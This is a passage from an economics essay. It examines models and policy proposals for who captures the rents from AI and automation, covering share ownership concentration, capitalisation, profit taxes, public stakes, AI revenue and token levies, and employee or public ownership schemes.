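Bayraktar presents the scenarios as illustrations and says plainly that no estimate supports some of the most important parameters. One is the effect of automation on people's chances of moving between low-skilled and high-skilled work. The baseline assumes that it pushes people down. Keeping the automation index at 0.526 and changing only this assumption gives:

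| Effect of automation on mobility | Low-skilled share of households | Output | Consumption | Net rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes people down (baseline) | 69% | 1.088 | 0.609 | 0.023 |
| None | 50% | 1.503 | 0.889 | 0.040 |
| Helps people up | 31% | 1.822 | 1.162 | 0.052 |

Without automation, output is 1.399 and consumption 1.246. So whether this technology shrinks or enlarges the economy depends on an assumption for which there is no evidence either way. The rent more than doubles between the top and bottom rows.

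Households in Bayraktar's model also move between skill levels purely by chance. When high-skilled workers earn almost eleven times as much as low-skilled ones, many people would presumably try to retrain, but these households can respond only by saving. *Automation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Santini, 2022) combines tasks and uninsured households in a similar way but lets people choose their education. Its model reproduces the rise in US consumption inequality between 1981 and 2008, and both the choice of education and the return on wealth matter for the result.

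Obsolescence is the other assumption without a direct estimate. In the middle row of the table, output is 7 percent higher than without automation but consumption is 29 percent lower. Most of that difference goes into replacing equipment, which takes 34 percent of output instead of 11. The optimistic scenario cuts the effect of automation on depreciation by more than nine tenths. It also changes six other parameters, so comparing the two scenarios can't isolate each parameter's effect.

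The computation is coarse at low levels of wealth, where precision matters most. It allows only 31 levels of wealth, from 0 to 18 in steps of 0.6. The poorest low-skilled group in the baseline has an average wealth of 0.56, less than one step. In the optimistic scenario, everyone with "little wealth" is at 0, 0.6 or 1.2. The finding that these households lose does not depend on the grid, because their pay falls so much, but the exact size of their loss and their estimated marginal propensity to consume might depend on it.

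The grid also influenced the choice of a 15 percent discount rate, because with much lower rates households save so much that they pile up at the top of the grid. Bayraktar explains that the rate is not an estimate of how impatient people are over a year. The length of a period therefore has no clear meaning, and a return of 13.8 or 0.6 percent is not a forecast of what savers will earn in a year. It is also unclear what "skill" represents, since a high-skilled spell that lasts 1.3 periods looks more like a good job than a university education, unless a period is very long.

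All the comparisons are between economies that have had time to settle, one with automation and one without. They leave out the years in between, when workers lose jobs they trained for and firms pay to reorganise. In the baseline, the capital stock also falls by a fifth during those years, and households can fund part of their consumption by running it down. The welfare gains from taxes leave out the consumption people would have to give up for a while to build the capital up again.

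The missing years matter especially for owners. The model fixes the price of a unit of capital at one, so share prices cannot jump when investors learn that firms will earn rents, and new savers get a share of the dividend without paying extra for it. In a real stock market, people who wanted that income would have to buy it from existing shareholders. At a return of 0.6 percent, a permanent claim to the domestic rent of 0.010 would be worth about 1.7, not far below the value of the whole capital stock. The figure would be lower if the new asset pushed returns up. Most of that value would go to whoever owned the firms when the news came, and later buyers would earn only the ordinary return on the price they paid.

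## Who owns the automating firms, and what taxes or wider ownership would change

In the United States, the shareholders who gain when investors first learn of a rent are mainly in the richest tenth of households. Bayraktar cites Federal Reserve figures for the third quarter of 2025, when the top 1 percent of households by wealth held 50.2 percent of household-owned company shares and mutual funds. The next 9 percent held 37.2 percent and the bottom half held 1.1 percent, leaving 11.5 percent for the 40 percent in between.

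International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) gives newer figures for the second quarter of 2026, with 50.9 percent for the top 1 percent and 0.6 percent for the bottom half. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* shows the bottom half with 1.1 percent in each of the previous four quarters. Half the country is unlikely to have sold nearly half of its shares in three months, so the drop may be a revision. According to the notes to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, the Fed bases these figures on a survey held every three years and extrapolates from the latest one.

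Many families own some shares, but most holdings are small. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, found that 56.4 percent of US households, about 76 million, owned funds (*Ownership of Mutual Funds and Shareholder Sentiment, 2025*, 2025). Only 19 percent own shares in individual companies, and their typical holding is $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). The bottom half of households owns $374 billion of stock in total, and the top 1 percent owns $32.9 trillion (Duprey, *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*, 2026). With about 135 million households in the country, that is an average of roughly $5,600 per household in the bottom half and $24 million in the top 1 percent.

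Ownership is similarly concentrated when people are ranked by income. In *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Morgan Stanley estimates that the top fifth of earners hold 87 percent of shares and funds, worth six times their yearly pay. The bottom two fifths own about as much as they earn in a year. That is over four times what the bottom half by wealth owns, probably because low earners include retired people with savings.

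The bank calculates that a top-earning household needs its shares to rise by 4 percent to make up for a 1 percent loss of pay. Its shares are worth six years' pay, so a 4 percent rise adds about a quarter of a year's pay. That gain replaces the lost 1 percent if the gain earns a little over 4 percent a year. By the same arithmetic, the shares of the bottom two fifths would have to rise by about 25 percent.

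### Pensions, foreign owners and private companies

Pensions are more evenly spread than shares and funds, and the Fed counts them separately. Households in the top 1 percent but below the top 0.1 percent own about 26 percent of shares and funds. They hold 10.6 percent of defined contribution pensions, whose value depends on the investments in the account (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*), and 5.0 percent of defined benefit pensions, which promise a fixed payment (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements*).

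A pension passes a rent on to the worker only if its payments depend on investment returns. If the payments are fixed and the fund's shares do well, the employer can pay less into it, so the gain goes to the employer's shareholders, or to taxpayers if the employer is a government.

These percentages cover only what American households own, but foreigners also own parts of American companies. If foreigners held a fifth of an automating firm, the bottom half's share of its rent would fall from 1.1 to about 0.9 percent.

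The Fed's figures for shares include privately held corporations, but they don't show who owns the AI companies among them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, note that ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated than ownership of listed shares. When such a company lists and ordinary savers can buy its shares, the price may already include most of the rent investors expect.

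### What shareholders spend out of a gain

Bayraktar uses the ownership figures to estimate how much spending a rise in share prices creates. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that the top fifth of earners spend 0.8 cents of an extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else 7.5 cents. If 87.4 percent of a gain goes to the first group and 12.6 percent to the second, each dollar adds

0.874 × 0.8 + 0.126 × 7.5 = 1.64 cents

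of spending. The two halves of this sum don't match, because the ownership shares are for the top tenth by wealth and the spending rates are for the top fifth by income. Fortunately, the mismatch hardly matters. With Morgan Stanley's 87 percent for the top fifth of earners, the answer is 1.67 cents. If every household received an equal part of the gain, it would be about 6.2 cents.

The 1.6 cents is the amount owners spend out of each dollar of share value, not each dollar of rent. If investors require a 5 percent return, a permanent rent of $1 a year adds about $20 to share value. That would raise spending by about 33 cents a year, assuming the Fed's rates describe a year's spending.

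Bayraktar then tries to judge whether AI is currently doing more good than harm. He starts with the 1.64 cents, adds 0.5 cents for higher pay across the economy, and subtracts 2.5 cents for pay that exposed workers lose, which gives −0.36 cents for each dollar of AI gains. He acknowledges that the last two inputs are assumptions, and the total could be from −1.9 to +1.6 cents within the ranges he considers. The total also combines spending with pay, so it doesn't measure demand.

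### Paying for a rent in the share price

Suppose a firm has $1,000 of ordinary capital, on which it earns a normal 5 percent, or $50 a year. Its shares are worth $1,000. Investors then learn that automation will bring it a rent of $100 a year for good. The shares rise until a buyer again earns 5 percent, which happens at

$1,000 + $100/0.05 = $3,000.

The share price rises to include the value of all the rents that investors expect, which economists call capitalisation. People who hold the shares when the price rises gain $2,000. A later buyer pays $3,000 for an income of $150 and earns the same 5 percent as on any other investment.

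A rent that ends after T years is worth less:

yearly rent × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] / r,

where r is the return that investors require. If competition will remove the $100 after five years, the rent adds only $433 to the price.

The benefit of owning a fifth of the firm therefore depends on when the owner got it and at what price:

| How the owner gets 20 percent (permanent rent) | Price paid | Yearly income | Income above a 5 percent return on the price |
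|---|---|---|---|
| Buys before the news | $200 | $30 | $20 |
| Buys after the news | $600 | $30 | $0 |
| Receives it as a gift after the news | $0 | $30 | $30 |

Wider share ownership does not spread the rent if the new owners buy at a market price that already reflects it. They may even lose money, because the price is based on a forecast. A pension fund that bought Anthropic's shares at the anticipated value of almost $2 trillion would earn a normal return if the expected rents materialized, and much less if rivals competed them away.

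Capitalisation also makes late taxes unfair. A new 20 percent tax on the rent would lower the share price from $3,000 to $2,600. Whoever holds a share that day loses $400, even if they bought it a week earlier for $3,000 and never earned any rent. The original owners, who sold with a gain of $2,000, pay nothing.

### A profit tax as a public stake

A tax on pure profit with refunds for losses pays the government the same amount it would get from buying a non-voting stake at cost. For example, a firm invests $1,000 in an automation project that is equally likely to bring in $1,300 or $850 a year later. Investors could have earned 5 percent elsewhere, so pure profit is the amount the project brings in minus $1,050.

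| | Good result | Bad result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure profit | $250 | −$200 | $25 |
| Government's gain from a 20 percent tax with refunds | $50 | −$40 | $5 |
| Government's gain from paying $200 for a 20 percent stake | $50 | −$40 | $5 |
| Government's gain from a 20 percent tax without refunds | $50 | $0 | $25 |

With refunds, the owners keep 80 percent of what a project earns above a normal return, so any project worth doing before the tax is still worth doing. The firm also has no reason to change its prices or the number of tasks it automates, because the choices that maximize profit also maximize 80 percent of it. This reasoning fails when the tax rate is 100 percent, as it is in Jackson and Kanik's result about taxing a monopolist.

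Without refunds, the same 20 percent rate takes the whole average profit of $25, and a slightly higher rate would stop the project. Many tax systems let a company set its losses against later profits, but that doesn't help a start-up that closes. The lack of refunds is the main way a profit tax weakens investment, and the effect is worst for risky projects, such as developing a new AI model. Where only one team could have made the invention, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's case of restricted entry, a tax can take more profit before the project stops being worthwhile.

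A stake that the government takes without paying can discourage investment. If the firm must hand over 20 percent of the project's revenue and still bear all the cost, it would get back $860 on average for its $1,000, so it doesn't invest. Taking a free stake in an existing firm can't undo past investments, but it may discourage new ones if investors expect the government to do it again.

A tax covers firms that don't exist yet, while a stake covers only firms the government partly owns. If a firm moves its profits abroad, the tax may no longer reach them, but the stake still pays. A later government can cut the tax rate or sell the shares.

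### The trouble with measuring a rent

Someone has to calculate pure profit before it can be taxed. In Barkai's firm with the laptops, a 20 percent tax on the $67,300 of pure profit would raise $13,460. But if the $67,300 was a return on software and designs missing from the firm's books, the tax would fall on ordinary investment.

Bayraktar proposes a surcharge on large firms' AI rents. These could be defined as profit or markup above a benchmark from before the firm adopted AI, as above-normal returns on software and similar assets, or by a formula that combines a firm's spending on AI with its unusually high profit margins. The money would go to low-wealth workers in exposed jobs through a refundable tax credit, which pays out in cash even if a worker owes no tax.

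All three definitions have problems. A company founded to sell AI has no earlier benchmark. At an older firm, profit may have risen because demand boomed or a rival closed, and a higher markup may only cover the fixed cost of adoption. In either case, the surcharge would fall on something other than an automation rent.

Bayraktar would also switch the surcharge on whenever his measure of AI's effects turns negative, and reduce or suspend it when the measure is positive. Since nobody yet knows whether the measure is positive or negative, firms could not predict what they would owe. They might delay reporting profits until the surcharge was off. In his model of the whole economy, even a modest tax on automation took nearly all the rent, but that tax applied to the amount of automation, regardless of profit.

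### Where $100 of rent would go

Suppose an automating firm earns a rent of $100. The government has a 20 percent claim on that rent, for which it paid nothing, and divides its $20 equally among all households. The first two columns assume that American households own the rest of the firm in the proportions of late 2025. The last two use Bayraktar's assumption that only 45 percent of the rent that goes to private owners reaches domestic households.

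| Who receives it | All domestic, no stake | All domestic, 20% stake | 45% domestic, no stake | 45% domestic, 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | $50.20 | $40.36 | $22.59 | $18.27 |
| Next 9 percent | $37.20 | $31.56 | $16.74 | $15.19 |
| Next 40 percent | $11.50 | $17.20 | $5.18 | $12.14 |
| Bottom half | $1.10 | $10.88 | $0.50 | $10.40 |
| Foreigners and others | – | – | $55.00 | $44.00 |

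The bottom half's income from the rent rises from about $1 to about $11. With the 2026 ownership figure of 0.6 percent, it would rise from $0.60 to about $10.50, so the doubt over that figure makes little difference. A 20 percent tax on the rent, paid out in the same way, gives the same result. If the government instead borrowed at 5 percent to buy the claim at its market value of $400, assuming the rent is permanent, interest would use up the whole $20 and the bottom half would still receive about $1.

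The sums may be small even after a tenfold rise. If automation rents in the United States came to $500 billion a year, an invented figure, the average household in the bottom half would receive about $80 now and about $810 with the stake. Duprey puts median full-time pay at $1,251 a week, so the larger sum would add less than a week's wages to a household's annual income.

If competition forced the firm to cut its prices until the $100 disappeared, buyers would keep the money. The bottom half would gain more from this than from the stake if it made more than about 11 percent of the purchases. But a government that owns a fifth of the rent has some reason to protect the firm from competition, because lower prices would cut its income.

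### Levies on AI revenue

Several American proposals would tax the sale of AI instead of the profit. Wossnig describes the main ones from 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of AI models. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10 percent surcharge on tokens, the pieces of text AI providers bill for, with the money reserved for displaced workers. The investor Mark Cuban wanted a fixed federal charge on each token. Mallory McMorrow, then a Senate candidate in Michigan, planned a token tax to fund retraining and other help for workers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on the energy that data centres use.

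Revenue is easier to measure than rent, but it is a poor guide to how much rent a firm earns. A 3 percent levy on all of Anthropic's revenue would have cost about $350 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than a third of its operating profit. In the third quarter, it would have cost $510 million and nearly doubled the operating loss. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the levy would raise about $2 billion a year, or $15 per American household.

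An AI company might not bear the cost of a levy on its revenue. Suppose a task costs $10 in wages, the leading AI company can do it at a cost of $6, and a rival can do it at a cost of $7. The leader charges $7 and keeps $1 in rent. A 3 percent levy on both companies' revenue raises the rival's break-even price to $7.22, so the leader can charge $7.22 too. After paying the levy, the leader still keeps $1, and the firms that use the AI and their customers bear the whole levy.

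If the $7 alternative is an open-weight model that adopting firms run themselves, nobody sells it, so the levy doesn't apply to it. The leader then can't raise its price, so it pays 21 cents in levy and keeps 79 cents. A revenue levy therefore reduces a seller's rent when its customers have an alternative that isn't subject to the levy, but customers can also avoid the levy by switching to that alternative.

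Wossnig also reports Dave Friedman's case against Cuban's version. A token is an accounting unit with no fixed value, and providers decide how to divide text into tokens, so they can reduce the number without changing the service. Friedman also estimates that token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a charge of $1 per million would be 10 percent of the price. A year later the same tokens would cost 5 cents, and the charge would be 20 times the price. A charge set as a percentage of revenue avoids these problems.

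Friedman also objects, as does the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, that taxing American providers makes foreign models more attractive. Whether it does depends on the tax's design. A tax on every sale to an American customer treats foreign and American companies alike, though it may be difficult to collect from foreign sellers.

Wossnig reports that the International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, advise against singling out AI for taxation and prefer broader taxes on capital or consumption. Brookings leans towards adding AI services to a value-added tax and exempting sales between businesses. Such a tax would be simple and would not discourage firms from automating, but it would fall largely on consumers and leave most automation rents untaxed.

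### Countries that import AI

For a country whose AI comes from abroad, a tax on sales may be the only one that works. Suppose a British firm replaces $100 of paid work with AI. It pays a $70 licence fee to an American company, spends $20 on its own costs and keeps $10 as profit. Wossnig notes that taxes take about a third of labour costs in rich countries, so the government used to collect about $33. A 25 percent tax on the firm's $10 profit collects $2.50. The firm can deduct the licence fee as an expense, so any rent in the fee appears only in the American company's accounts. A tax on robots raises nothing because the firm uses no robots, and a tax on computing doesn't reach servers abroad. A 10 percent withholding tax, which the British firm deducts from the fee when it pays the American company, raises $7.

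In Wossnig's simulations of a country in this position, the foreign AI rent is about an eighth of output. Foreigners use part of it to buy domestic companies and eventually own about 70 percent of the capital, or almost all of it if the rent grows as AI takes over more work. A wealth tax on residents doesn't help because it doesn't cover what foreigners own. The rent can be taxed through a withholding tax or a levy on AI revenue in the country where customers use the AI. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the foreign supplier already charges the most that adopters will pay, so it would have to bear such a levy itself. Where several suppliers compete, though, British adopters would probably pay most of it.

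A country that owns the technology can tax the profit, so for the United States the difficulty is inequality among residents. In Wossnig's simulations, taxes on wealth reduce the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while income taxes that fund a universal income leave it almost unchanged. The universal income still gives poor households money to spend, even if they don't accumulate wealth. The wealth tax result assumes that rich people respond only mildly, with a 2 percent tax reducing declared wealth by 1.5 percent and eventually moving about 4 percent of household shares abroad.

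The model also values shares at what the firm's capital cost, so foreigners buying British companies, or a state fund buying shares out of a budget surplus, pay nothing for expected rents. At realistic share prices, both would get less for their money. The rent of an eighth of output is also an assumption. Wossnig calls it conservative, but it would be too high if open-weight models kept fees close to cost.

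### Should governments share out models or machines?

Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, the owners of chips and robots will receive a growing share of income, eventually close to all of it. In their framework, production needs both machines and the instructions that operate them, and neither can easily replace the other. Instructions become plentiful because software can be copied almost instantly onto any available hardware, while chips and robots remain scarce because they take time and materials to build.

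They conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of machines, or the income from them, would lower inequality permanently. Examples are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive capital, and a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. If capital's share of income doubles from 40 to 80 percent, a 20 percent tax on capital income raises 16 percent of national income instead of 8 percent. Revenue from a 20 percent tax on wages, which might have funded the same payments at the start, falls from 12 percent of national income to 4 percent.

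Wossnig expects the lasting surplus to come from owning AI models, while Growiec and colleagues expect it to come from owning hardware. The outcome depends on whether good models stay exclusive. If only two or three companies have one, they can charge for it, and the rent goes to their shareholders. If anyone can download one, the money goes to the owners of chips, power and data centres. Growiec and colleagues would call that money "rents", but much of it would be an ordinary return on capital, because they use the word for capital income in general and leave market power out of their framework.

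A country that imports AI would find hardware easier to tax, because a data centre within its borders can't leave. Suppose capital receives 80 percent of income and foreigners own 60 percent of it. Residents then receive 52 percent of the country's output in wages and capital income. A 20 percent tax on all capital income in the country raises 16 percent of output, and more than half of that comes from foreigners. Giving every resident an equal share of the domestically owned capital would make residents more equal but would not change the 48 percent that goes to foreigners. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to residents whether that money goes to foreigners or to AI systems that act for themselves.

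### Owning your replacement

In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman (2014) argues for making workers part-owners. He asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn what they earn. A worker who owns the robot keeps the same income and gains free time, but if someone else owns it, the worker has to look for a new job, probably at lower pay.

The example assumes that the robot keeps earning the old wage. But if anyone can buy the same robot, competition leaves its owner only a normal return. At a normal return of 5 percent, a worker needs $1 million of capital to replace $50,000 of yearly pay. A household with $1 million in shares is wealthier than about four in five American families, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026).

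Freeman lists pension funds and mutual funds as ways to spread ownership but prefers shares in the worker's own employer. A trust can hold these shares for employees, or the firm can pay employees partly in shares, options or a portion of profits. He reports that firms that do this perform better on average because people work harder and smarter. The United States gave employee share plans tax advantages in 1974, and by 2014 they covered about 11 million workers. Around half of American employees received some pay through profit-sharing, options or shares.

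He thinks employee ownership plans have a better chance than redistribution, because governments are short of money, unions are weak, and people of very different politics like the idea. But giving workers free shares costs the existing owners as much as a tax of the same size. If workers accept lower wages in exchange, they are paying for the shares themselves.

Worker shareholding also ties a person's job and savings to the same firm. Under the constant markup described earlier, when half the firms in a market automated, yearly profit at each of the others fell from $25,000 to $16,600. Employees who owned a tenth of one of these firms would see their share of the profit fall from $2,500 to $1,660 just as their jobs became less secure, and would have done better owning shares in a rival that automated. A fund that holds the whole market avoids this dependence on one firm, but it removes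 most of the incentive to work harder, since one person's effort barely affects the fund's value.

Employees of the automating firm are in a better position, provided they keep their shares when the firm lets them go. Profit-sharing usually ends when the job ends. A plan tied to employment gives nothing to people without a job or to the many workers whose employers earn no rent.

### Public funds and individual accounts

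A public wealth fund can hold shares in hundreds of companies for everyone, including people who have never worked for any of them. It can pay everyone the same amount, as in the $100 example, and they don't need to save to receive it. In some of Wossnig's simulations, governments with enough tax revenue build such a fund from budget surpluses. A government without a surplus has to borrow to buy the shares, and the fund then gains only if they earn more than the interest on the debt. They probably would on average, because shares are riskier than government bonds, but that extra return compensates taxpayers for bearing the risk and is not an automation rent.

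The usual objection to a public fund that owns shares in companies is political control. A fund with voting shares could press companies to keep a factory open in an important constituency or to hire people with political connections. Ministers might also use it to rescue firms that ought to close. Non-voting shares would prevent some of this, but the public would then have no say if managers paid themselves the rent. With either kind of share, a government could still spend the dividends on something other than payments to households.

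Individual accounts put the shares in each person's name, which makes it harder for politicians to direct the companies or take the money back. If the government puts $1,000 into a share fund for every newborn and it earns 5 percent a year, each child has about $2,400 at 18. That helps a child whose parents own nothing, but almost all of it comes from the government's gift and the normal return on it, because the fund buys shares at prices that already include the expected rents. The children gain from the rents only if they turn out larger than investors expected when the fund bought the shares.

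If companies had to give the accounts new shares for free, the children would also receive part of the expected rent, with the same risk to investment as any other free stake. Owners who could sell their shares might do so early, and poor families with urgent bills would be the most likely to sell. A rule against selling before 18 would prevent that, but then the family of a newly displaced worker couldn't use the account.
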